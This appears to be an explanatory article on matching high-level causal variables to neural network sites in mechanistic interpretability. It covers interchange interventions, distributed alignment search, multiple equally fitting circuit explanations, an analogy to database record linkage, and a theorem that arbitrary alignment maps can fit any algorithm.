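# Matching High-Level Causal Variables to Neural Representations When Several Matches Fit

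## High-level variables, neural sites and the matching problem

Causal abstraction is a framework for explaining a neural network by a much simpler causal model that solves the same task. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks run. An explanation needs a causal model with few enough variables for a person to follow, and a statement of which part of the network carries each variable. Finding those parts is a matching problem. Several matches can fit well, and a researcher then has to decide which one to report, or whether to single one out at all.

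Database researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. They match records when two files describe some of the same people but share no identification number, and they match columns when two tables hold the same information under different column names. Their methods include ways to score a doubtful match and to decline to make one.

In a small task called hierarchical equality, the input is four objects, W, X, Y and Z. The correct output is 1 if W = X and Y = Z are both true or both false, and 0 otherwise. Psychologists have long used the task to test relational reasoning. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) label each object with a number from 1 to 100. They write $z_{WX}$ for the variable that is 1 when W = X, and $z_{YZ}$ for the variable that is 1 when Y = Z. The output is 1 exactly when $z_{WX} = z_{YZ}$. For example, (1, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 3, 4) both give 1, and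 (1, 1, 1, 2) gives 0.

A trained network need not solve the task in the obvious way, by computing the two equalities and comparing them. It could compute only $z_{WX}$ as an intermediate step, or just store which object came first, and leave the remaining computation to the last step. Both alternatives give the right output on every input. Other simple tasks also have several correct solutions. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, shows four causal models for deciding whether a number lies between two bounds. Researchers can't tell such models apart from inputs and outputs alone, so they have to intervene inside the network.

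### Causal models, sites and alignments

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. For example, if the input is (1, 1, 2, 2) and a researcher fixes $z_{WX}$ at 0, the output becomes 0, although the four objects have not changed.

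A neural network is also a causal model under this definition. Its variables are the neurons, and its weights and activation functions define its mechanisms. A researcher can therefore intervene on the network as well as on the simple model. The variables of the simple model are called high-level variables. A site is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as one neuron, a group of neurons, or a subspace of a layer's activations (the list of numbers the layer produces for a given input).

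An alignment between the two models is a pair $\langle \Pi, \pi \rangle$. The partition $\Pi$ divides the network's variables into non-overlapping cells, with one cell $\Pi_V$ for each high-level variable $V$ and an optional cell $\Pi_\bot$ for variables not used in the explanation. For each $V$, $\pi$ contains a map $\pi_V$ from settings of the neurons in $\Pi_V$ to values of $V$.

In the same work, Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand for hierarchical equality with three shapes as objects. Four of the eight neurons in its first hidden layer respond only to the first pair of objects and together encode how far apart those two objects are; the other four do the same for the second pair. The natural alignment assigns the first four neurons to $z_{WX}$ and the last four to $z_{YZ}$, and puts the second hidden layer in the unused cell. The researcher gets the value maps for the hidden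 neurons by running inputs through both models and pairing the activations in each variable's cell with the value that variable takes on the same input. If the same activations are ever paired with two different values, the alignment fails.

The simple model is an abstraction of the network under an alignment when, for every intervention $i$ on whole cells,

$$\tau(\mathcal{N}_i) = \mathcal{C}_{\omega(i)}.$$

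Here $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the state of the network after the intervention, $\tau$ translates that state into values of the high-level variables, and $\mathcal{C}_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the causal model after the corresponding high-level intervention. Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. The hand-built network meets this condition exactly. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two. Geiger and colleagues provide code that verifies the condition.

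### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, the field's main experimental tool, a researcher runs the network on a base input while setting a site to the value it takes on a different input, called the source. The same operation on the causal model sets one high-level variable to the value it takes on the source input and recomputes whatever depends on it.

Suppose the base input is (1, 1, 2, 2) and the source input is (1, 2, 3, 4). On the base, $z_{WX} = 1$ and $z_{YZ} = 1$, so the output is 1. On the source, both variables are 0, so the output is again 1. If we copy only $z_{WX}$ from the source into the base, the model has $z_{WX} = 0$ and $z_{YZ} = 1$, and it outputs 0 because the two differ. Neither input produces a 0 by itself. So if a researcher swaps the site thought to carry $z_{WX}$ in the same way and the network outputs 0, that is decent evidence that something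 inside the network behaves like one half of the comparison.

It is not yet evidence about which half, because moving $z_{YZ}$ from source to base would also have given 0. A different source, (1, 2, 3, 3), separates the two variables because it has $z_{WX} = 0$ and $z_{YZ} = 1$. The table gives the expected output for the base (1, 1, 2, 2), depending on what the swapped site carries.

| The site carries | Source (1, 2, 3, 4) | Source (1, 2, 3, 3) |
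|---|---|---|
| $z_{WX}$ | 0 | 0 |
| $z_{YZ}$ | 0 | 1 |
| the final output | 1 | 0 |
| nothing the network uses | 1 | 1 |

Each source alone splits the candidates into two groups of two, but together the sources single out one row. The same logic applies to a larger network with more candidates and more sources, but there is still a risk that two candidates agree on every pair tested.

The usual summary of many such tests is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a site $S$, a high-level variable $V$ and a set $D$ of base and source inputs,

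$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x_b,\,x_s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \mathcal{N}(x_b;\ S \leftarrow S(x_s)) = \mathcal{C}(x_b;\ V \leftarrow V(x_s)) \,\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree once translated into the same terms, and 0 otherwise. IIA is the share of pairs for which the intervened network's output matches the causal model's prediction.

The score depends heavily on the choice of pairs. In hierarchical equality, an intervention on $z_{WX}$ flips the output exactly when it changes the variable's value. A site with no effect is therefore right on every pair whose source leaves $z_{WX}$ unchanged. It scores 0.50 if half the pairs are of that kind, and about 0.98 if a researcher draws all the objects at random from a hundred, because W and X then almost never coincide.

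For this reason Chang and colleagues split the score into sensitivity, the accuracy on pairs whose source changes the variable's value, and invariance, the accuracy on pairs whose source leaves it unchanged. The useless site has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity. They also note that a high IIA supports a match only on the pairs evaluated and does not establish an abstraction. The condition $\tau(\mathcal{N}_i) = \mathcal{C}_{\omega(i)}$ must hold for every permitted intervention and every variable, whereas IIA compares final outputs on a sample.

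### Distributed alignment search

Early work on causal abstraction looked for sites among groups of neurons, trying one group after another. That search is slow, and it assumes that each variable has neurons to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network how the assumption fails. The network computes "p and q", with true as 1 and false as 0. Its two hidden neurons hold

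$$h_1 = p\cos 20^\circ - q\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = p\sin 20^\circ + q\cos 20^\circ,$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Let the base be p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1. Moving p from source to base should turn the answer to "true". Swapping neuron $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false", and a researcher who looked only at neurons would conclude that the network has no variable for p. But if one rotates the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly p and q. Swapping the first of them and rotating forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer is "true".

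Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding such a rotation. The researcher picks a layer, a variable and a number k, and then the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the network on a base and on a source, and record the layer's activations $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates them into new coordinates.
3. Replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
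4. Multiply by $R^{-1}$ to return to the original coordinates, and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare the output with the one that the causal model predicts for the same interchange, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

If $R_k$ stands for the k rows of $R$ that define the chosen subspace, steps 2 to 4 amount to replacing $h_b$ with

$$h_b + R_k^{\top}(R_k h_s - R_k h_b).$$

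Training changes only $R$, leaving the network and the causal model fixed, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also states. The alignment map is the function that a researcher applies to the activations before dividing them into sites. DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of the intervention permits any invertible function, including a non-linear one.

With DAS, researchers have to find the layer and k by trial and error. Later variants automate parts of this search. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k, and *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) picks the positions in the text as well as the subspace. Chang and colleagues first use optimal transport to narrow down the locations. Researchers still use the basic method, for instance in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026).

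On hierarchical equality, DAS does much better than a search over neurons. In the 2023 paper that introduced it, Geiger and colleagues trained a network with 16 neurons per layer and looked for both equality variables at once. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first hidden layer. The best alignment found by a brute-force search over groups of neurons scored 0.60 there, and the neuron-based alignment closest to the DAS solution scored 0.73. In the third layer DAS fell to 0.50, presumably because the network has already combined the two equalities into an answer by then. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used for training, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works. But when Chang and colleagues tested DAS on held-out pairs across ten runs, they found a sensitivity of 0.994 and an invariance above 0.999 for $z_{WX}$.

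Among the alternative models, the one with only $z_{WX}$ scored up to 0.99 in a wider network, as expected, since a network that computes both equalities also computes the left one. The model that stores the first object stayed near 0.50.

### The same problem in databases

Record linkage is the task of deciding which records in two files describe the same person or thing when no shared identifier exists. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) gives the example of one file of first-born babies across a country and another of later deliveries, which researchers link by partial clues such as birth year and postal code. For each pair of records, the researcher lists how well each field agrees, and this list is called the comparison vector. In the classical theory, described in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), the researcher compares how probable that vector is for two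 records of the same person with how probable it is for two records of different people, then classifies the pair as a link, a possible link or a non-link. The researcher can miss a true link or make a false one (*Analysis of Linked Files*, 2024). False links are an especially large danger because wrong pairs vastly outnumber right ones. Two files of a thousand people each, without duplicates, give a million pairs and at most a thousand true matches. *Neural Networks for Entity Matching* (Barlaug and Gulla, 2021) adds that the files sometimes do not contain enough information to decide, so a person with outside knowledge has to help.

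Schema matching is the task of deciding which columns of two databases correspond in meaning, such as "DOB" in one table and "birth_date" in another. The evidence is mainly column names and values, though data types, constraints and table structure can also help. In the formulation of *Correspondences as Decisions* (2026), a matcher ranks all target columns for each source column, which may have no true match, one, or several. Ranking keeps the evidence separate from the decision about which columns to accept as matches. That decision can be hard because what a database physically contains often does not settle what its designers meant, as *Specification-Driven Data Architecture Reconstruction* (2026) observes.

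The terms of the three problems line up fairly well.

| Causal abstraction | Schema matching | Record linkage |
|---|---|---|
| High-level variable | Source column | Record in the first file |
| Site | Candidate column | Candidate record in the second file |
| Results of interchange interventions, pair by pair | Similarity of names and values | Comparison vector |
| Alignment | Set of column correspondences | Set of links |
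| Unused cell | Columns without a counterpart | Records without a partner |

No published work appears to compare causal abstraction with record linkage or schema matching. The comparison here is an analogy, and it fails in at least two ways.

The more serious difference from schema matching is in the candidates. A table's columns exist before matching starts, but the candidate sites in a network include every subspace of every layer, and there are infinitely many of those. DAS constructs its candidate by optimizing the same score that later serves as evidence for the match. A schema matcher with the same freedom could combine the target's columns into new ones until one of them agreed with the source. Sun and colleagues worry about a version of this problem, in which a powerful enough search injects new information into the network instead of finding what was already there.

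The analogy also breaks down over whether there is a correct match. Two records either describe the same person or they don't, even if nobody can check. For networks, we rarely have an answer key. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had to train a model to contain a known answer so they could score one family of interpretability methods against it. On ordinary language models, they used the effects of interventions to compare methods for locating causal variables, and DAS performed best. There may not even be a correct answer to find, because if two alignments both satisfy the definition of abstraction, it isn't clear what would make one of them right.

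Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over database researchers because they can run experiments. Someone linking birth records is limited to the fields in the files. To distinguish between two candidates in a network, a researcher can design a new source input, like (1, 2, 3, 3) above, on which the candidates predict different outputs.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

An assignment of variables to sites is underdetermined when two or more alignments pass every test a researcher ran. This can happen in three ways, which need different remedies.

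One variable may have several sites, each of which works alone. Chang and colleagues encountered this when they tested Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, on multiple-choice questions. One variable in their causal model is the letter of the correct answer. A full DAS search placed it in 512 dimensions of layer 20, while a DAS search guided by optimal transport placed it in 128 dimensions of layer 24. Those locations come from a single run, but the accuracies averaged over five runs were 0.870 and 0.869, respectively. Information moves forward through a network, so both sites may well carry the letter. If so, naming one layer as "the" location would be arbitrary. Database matching has a similar problem when a questionnaire asks the same thing twice to catch careless answers. *LoStBench* (2026), a benchmark built on repeated surveys, notes that many matching algorithms rule out duplicate matches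 by design, so they suit such data badly.

Several variables may instead match one site. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. In layer 9, DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace that behaved perfectly (IIA 1.00) like a variable for "the first word entails the second". A second rotation then split the subspace into parts that behaved like the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The site therefore fits both the entailment relation and the pair of words that determines it. The same split on the $z_{WX}$ subspace in hierarchical equality gave an IIA of about 0.51, which is chance, so that network seems to store the relation itself.

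Finally, one variable may be spread over several sites, none of which is enough on its own. In the 20-degree network, p is spread over both neurons. Something similar happens with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a list of features, most of them zero for any given input. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), a concept that has one feature in a small autoencoder may be split among several more specific features in a larger one.

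Schema matching tends not to distinguish the first of these cases from the last. *Schemora* (2025) defines a column's match as the set of target columns that have the same meaning or that together represent the same information. Both are one-to-many matches, but a researcher can drop one of two copies of a birth date without losing information, which isn't true of separate columns for day, month and year.

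Swapping a network's sites one at a time and then all together doesn't always distinguish copies of a variable, which should each work alone, from fragments, which should work only jointly. Suppose two neurons each hold a full copy of $z_{WX}$ and the next layer averages them. Swapping one copy moves the average only halfway, so the output may not flip and the copies look like fragments. Checking whether the variable's value can be read from each site alone doesn't distinguish them reliably either. In the 20-degree network, p can be read from $h_1$ alone, because $h_1$ is above 0.3 exactly when p is true, but swapping $h_1$ alone gives the wrong answer.

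## A small XOR network with many perfect matches

A language model has too many candidate alignments to list, so a researcher who finds one good alignment can't tell how many others would have scored as well. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore trained networks small enough for a computer to try every candidate. Their main example learns exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits, A and B, is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output. The tests cover all four possible inputs.

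### Two exhaustive searches

One search starts from an algorithm, and many formulas compute XOR. For example, a network could compute "A or B" and "A and B" and check that only the first is true, or it could compute "A without B" and "B without A" and check whether either is true. Each formula gives a causal model with its own intermediate variables. The search assigns each variable to a group of neurons and runs interchange interventions on it for all 16 pairs of base and source inputs. An alignment (a "mapping" in the paper) is perfect if its IIA is 1 for every variable, and minimal if it needs every neuron it includes. Without the second condition, adding an idle neuron to a group would have counted as a new alignment.

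The other search starts from the network. A circuit is a part of a network that still gives the right outputs when a researcher switches off the rest. For each perfect circuit, the search labels every neuron with a logic gate and a cutoff. Activations above the cutoff count as 1, and those below it count as 0. The labels form a valid interpretation if they fit the activations on all four inputs.

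The first search found 159 perfect minimal alignments for two candidate algorithms in the example network. The second found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

Other small networks gave similar results. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, presumably because the same few neurons had to compute every gate. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks, although they also have far more neurons. Less encouragingly, the searches also found explanations in untrained networks, and a later theorem shows that sufficiently flexible alignment maps can match almost any network to any algorithm.

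### Which explanations conflict

Many of these explanations are near-duplicates. The paper's appendix describes another XOR network of the same size, which has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. One of its circuits uses two neurons in the first hidden layer, labeled here as $h_1$ and $h_2$, and two in the second, $g_1$ and $g_2$. This circuit has 24 valid interpretations, few enough to compare by hand.

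In half of them, $h_1$ computes NAND ("not both") and $h_2$ computes NOR ("neither"). In the other half, the roles are reversed. Both assignments can be valid because the gate each neuron computes depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of −0.003, $h_1$ behaves like NAND, and with a cutoff of 0.321 it behaves like NOR. This is only possible if $h_1$ is highest when both bits are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. The same holds for $h_2$, with cutoffs of 0.230 and 0.693. Each neuron's value therefore depends on how many bits are 1, and either gate can be read from either neuron. The two halves can place NAND in different neurons because both reduce a three-level quantity to a two-valued variable.

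The table shows the values under one choice of cutoffs.

| Input (A, B) | $h_1$ (NAND) | $h_2$ (NOR) | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Some interpretations label $g_2$ as "$h_1$ or $h_2$", and others label it as a copy of $h_1$. The labels differ only when $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$, but no input produces that combination because it would require both bits to be 1 and both to be 0. Merging all labels that agree on the combinations the four inputs do produce reduces the 24 interpretations to six.

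But merging them would hide a disagreement about what the output neuron computes. According to one interpretation, it negates $g_1$ and ignores $g_2$. According to another, it gives 1 only when $g_1 = 0$ and $g_2 = 1$. If we take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source and swap only $g_2$, the circuit has $g_1 = 0$ and $g_2 = 0$, a combination that no ordinary input produces. The first interpretation predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0, so at most one can be correct. The search counts both as valid because it compares the labels with activations only on ordinary inputs.

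The algorithm-first search does use interventions, but its count includes a different kind of duplicate. In the same network, it tried 56 formulas and found 12 alignments for four of them. Some of the 12 differ only in that one formula has "A and B" where another has its negation. A site that holds a bit also holds its negation, and an interchange intervention copies both at once, so no such test can separate the two variables. They can therefore be treated as one variable without losing information. Other alignments appear to map to different neurons that carry the same content. These alignments can all be correct at once, though each is incomplete.

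A fair count of disagreements would therefore be much smaller than 159 or 45,500. It would include only explanations that predict different results for some experiment, as the two readings of the output neuron do.

### What the counting rules leave out

The counts are too low in other respects, because the algorithm-first search covers only whole neurons and would miss a variable like p in the 20-degree network. A search over subspaces as well as neurons would find at least as many perfect alignments, and probably far more. But the paper defines IIA for one variable at a time. Swapping several variables together, from different sources, could eliminate some alignments that pass when each variable is tested separately.

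The minimality rule can also discard the right answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a network copies one input bit, X, to two neurons, u and v, and outputs "u or v". If a researcher switches off either neuron alone, the output is still right, so {u}, {v} and {u, v} are all perfect circuits. Minimality discards {u, v} and leaves a tie between the other two. No general preference for simplicity can break that tie, because exchanging u and v leaves the network unchanged.

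Interventions give a different answer. If X = 0 and a researcher sets u to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {v} predicts 0 because it doesn't include u. Only {u, v} predicts the result of every such intervention. IIA supports the same conclusion. Swapping u alone gives the right output on three of the four pairs of base and source, and fails when the base is 1 and the source is 0 because v is still 1. Swapping both neurons gives the right output on all four pairs.

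A stricter definition of "minimal" wouldn't help here. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four notions of minimality, and the strongest accepts only circuits with the smallest possible number of components. Both {u} and {v} qualify. Additional tests are more useful, because they can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, though, it is hard to know which tests to add.

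### Variables that agree on every tested input

The XOR tests cover every input. With language models researchers can only sample, and the sample may hide the difference between two variables altogether.

Suppose a network receives two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It copies $x_1$ to its output through a site S and never uses $x_2$. A researcher tests it only on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and considers two causal models. In both, the output copies the bit that S carries, which is $x_1$ in one model and $x_2$ in the other.

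| Base | Source | Network after swapping S | Prediction if S carries $x_1$ | Prediction if S carries $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both models have an IIA of 1.00 on the two tested inputs, although the second model's account of what causes the output is incorrect. Only the last row, which uses a source outside the tested set, distinguishes them.

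The formula for IIA shows that this holds generally. A variable V enters the score only through its value on the source, $V(x_s)$, and through the output that the causal model computes from that value. If $V(x) = V'(x)$ on every tested input, and the two models compute the output in the same way from V and V′, then

$$\mathcal{C}(x_b;\ V \leftarrow V(x_s)) = \mathcal{C}'(x_b;\ V' \leftarrow V'(x_s))$$

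for every pair. The two variables then get identical scores at every site. More pairs drawn from the same inputs won't change this, and neither will a better search.

One could attach a condition to the explanation, such as "valid when $x_1 = x_2$". Its predictions are then correct, but the stated cause is still wrong, and anyone who tries to control the network by changing $x_2$ alone will fail. No finite set of inputs can remove the problem completely, because one can always construct a second network that behaves identically on that set and differently on an input outside it. To extend an explanation beyond the tested inputs, a researcher has to assume something about how networks generalize.

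A milder form of this confusion occurs in real models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed nothing. The neurons hold nearly the same values on every question, so they may carry something the whole task needs rather than information about any particular capital. Swapping activations between questions can distinguish these two possibilities, but zeroing can't.

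Narrow test sets also produce explanations that don't work on other inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits separately for different variants of the same task. Only 43 of 136 pairs of variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant's inputs.

### Many circuits in larger models

Later work has looked for the same multiplicity in pretrained language models, which are too large to search exhaustively. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but each was right on every test sentence. As the researchers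 found more circuits, up to 20, the number of connections shared by all of them kept shrinking.

Yavuz searched exhaustively, but only within a group of 12 neurons, testing all 4,096 subsets. One question has the answer "Scar", and to reach it a model must first work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Copying the 12 neurons' activations from the simpler question about the main character often makes the model answer "Simba" instead. Among the chains of questions where copying all 12 flipped the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it in 3 of 10 chains for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This is weaker evidence than a perfect alignment. Copying activations from an unrelated chain also disrupted the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is unrelated to Simba.

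Different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying tokens, the units of text a model reads, from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits looked specialized, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between the groups also worked. The same tests did find a difference in small transformers that the team had trained to use two separate rules, so they can detect at least some differences. For repeated searches, Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that most runs select.

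In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small while varying the search objective, the method of switching off components, the evaluation metric and other settings, all taken from published code. Mahale then turned each circuit into a standard statement about where the model does the task and how many parts it uses. Across 7,561 settings, two randomly chosen statements differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behavior to early layers, and the next most common attributed it to late layers. The circuits' behavior also agreed barely more than chance would predict, so they weren't interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

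The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and varied the inputs, whereas Mahale compared circuits ranging from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statements, the disagreement fell to 27%. That is still high for a question as basic as which layers perform the computation, though the figure comes from one model and one task.

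### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Researchers often write as if there were only one circuit to find. Méloux and colleagues collect phrases such as "the curve circuit" and "discover the circuit" from well-known papers, none of which argues that the circuit is unique. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. If understanding a network means finding the algorithm it really runs, the field needs stricter criteria than it has now. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network's behavior, and several explanations may do this equally well.

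There are good reasons to take the pragmatic view. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends on what its user wants to do with it, since a crude intervention requires less detail than a guarantee about performance. Some research groups have changed their work accordingly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that a Google DeepMind team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for methods it can check on concrete tasks. For example, Nanda cites work at Anthropic in which simple changes to a model's activations were more effective than complex methods.

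But the pragmatic reply works only where the surviving explanations predict the same result for the intervention someone plans to make. The two readings of the XOR circuit's output neuron predict every ordinary output equally well. Suppose an engineer wants to force the output to 0 by setting $g_2$ to 0. This works under one reading but does nothing under the other. The engineer needs to know which reading is right about $g_2$, but doesn't need a unique explanation of the whole network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues similarly, in statistical terms, that once a researcher has fixed the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, there is an objective answer to whether one explanation is best or several tie. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them.

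Uniqueness also matters when other people have to check the result. Mahale is thinking of the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Two competent auditors who examine the same model should file compatible accounts, but an explanation can be useful to one auditor and still conflict with the other's.

For some questions, a researcher can avoid choosing an explanation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an algorithm without identifying it. They generate variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether representations differ more between the two models than among variants of one. On a task with six known algorithms, the average similarity score was 0.43 between different sorting-based algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and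 counting algorithms. This method could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one, but it doesn't show which site carries a variable, so the engineer with the XOR circuit would still have to run the swap on $g_2$.

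## Random networks that match any algorithm

The XOR searches covered only whole neurons and DAS covers only rotations, but an alignment map can be any invertible function of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for its task, some such map gives a perfect match. They also trained powerful maps on untrained networks with random weights and reached an IIA of up to 100%.

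### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a network and a causal model that give the same outputs on the same inputs. If five assumptions hold, there is an alignment map under which the causal model correctly predicts the result of every interchange intervention, including those that swap several variables at once.

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and for digital images.
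- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer (input-injectivity). Every layer therefore keeps all the information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that makes the network produce it (output-surjectivity).
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
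- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are input-injective with probability 1 when their weights are random, if one ignores rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. Output-surjectivity can fail in a language model whose layers are too narrow for its vocabulary, because some tokens can then never receive the highest probability. Earlier work that they cite found this to be rare in practice.

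### Why the proof works

The main idea is easiest to see with one variable in one layer.

1. Give every input its own serial number. Let the map turn the activations for an input into a list that has this number in every coordinate. Injectivity makes this possible, because the activations identify the input.
2. Assign one coordinate to the variable. Anyone who knows the serial number can look up the input and work out the variable's value.
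3. Swap that coordinate. The list now has the source's number in one place and the base's number everywhere else. No input produces a mixed list like this, so the researcher is still free to choose which activations it stands for.
4. Look up both inputs, work out what the causal model predicts, and choose activations from which the network gives that output. Surjectivity guarantees that there are some.

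An invertible map also needs different activations for each mixed list. There are always enough, because a small change to the activations doesn't change the network's output. A continuous region of activations therefore produces each output, and that region contains more points than there are mixed lists.

Suppose the base (1, 1, 2, 2) has number 17, the source (1, 2, 3, 4) has number 42, and the layer has two coordinates. The map turns the base into (17, 17) and the source into (42, 42), and the swap gives (42, 17). If the causal model contains $z_{WX}$, it predicts an output of 0, so the map sends (42, 17) to activations that make the network output 0. If the causal model stores only the first object, it predicts an output of 1, because both inputs start with the same object. A different map can send (42, 17) to activations that produce this output, so both models get a perfect score on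 the same network.

The serial numbers work like keys in a database. A customer number determines the customer's date of birth, because one can look it up, but nobody would say that the column of customer numbers means "date of birth". In the proof, every coordinate is a key and the map contains the lookup table. The network only has to give different inputs different internal states and be able to produce each output.

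Requiring the activations after a swap to resemble those from real inputs wouldn't help. Any real activations that give the desired output are surrounded by infinitely many others that also give it, so the map can produce some that are arbitrarily close to the real ones.

The assumption that the network solves the task matters only when the base and the source are the same input, because the swap then changes nothing and the network gives its original output. On every other pair, the construction works even for a network that can't do the task, as long as it can produce every output. The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find one or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others.

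### More powerful maps on hierarchical equality

Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment on a network with three layers of 16 neurons to see what a researcher would find in practice. They used three types of alignment map, from simplest to most powerful: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a rotation, as in DAS, and a reversible residual network, or RevNet. A RevNet's input can always be computed from its output, and adding layers or widening it makes it more powerful. They trained the maps on 1.28 million interventions and tested them on 10,000 new ones.

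When the map was a rotation, the IIA for the equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, as in the earlier results. When the map was a ten-layer RevNet, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The drop depends on the map, so it is weaker evidence than it seemed about where the network combines the two equalities.

On a network with random weights, the most powerful maps reached an IIA above 80% in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50%. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

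The model that stores only the first object stayed near 50% with every map, including the RevNet, which seems to contradict the theorem. This is probably because the RevNet was too small to hold the lookup table. When trained on only 1,000 interventions, it fitted them with an IIA above 99%, but when trained on the full set, it never exceeded 55%, even on the training data. The network also makes the task hard by placing inputs with the same two equality values close together. In the third layer, the closest pair with the same values was about 45 times closer than the closest pair with different values. A low score can therefore reflect the limits of the map, even if the information is in the network.

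The most informative experiment used networks trained to implement a known algorithm. The task has six objects and three equalities, a, b and c. The correct output is "(a and b) or (b and c)", which is the same as "b and (a or c)". One algorithm computes "a and b" and "b and c" as intermediate variables, and the other computes b and "a or c". Sutter and colleagues trained one network for each algorithm, using interchange interventions to make 12 neurons in the second layer carry each variable. They then froze the networks and tested both algorithms on each network.

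| Intermediate variables the network learned | IIA of the true algorithm, rotation | IIA of the other algorithm, rotation | With a RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a and b", "b and c" | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | almost no difference |
| b, "a or c" | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | 1.00 for both |

Rotations identified the right algorithm in both networks. The RevNet could no longer tell the two apart.

### Language models that cannot do the task

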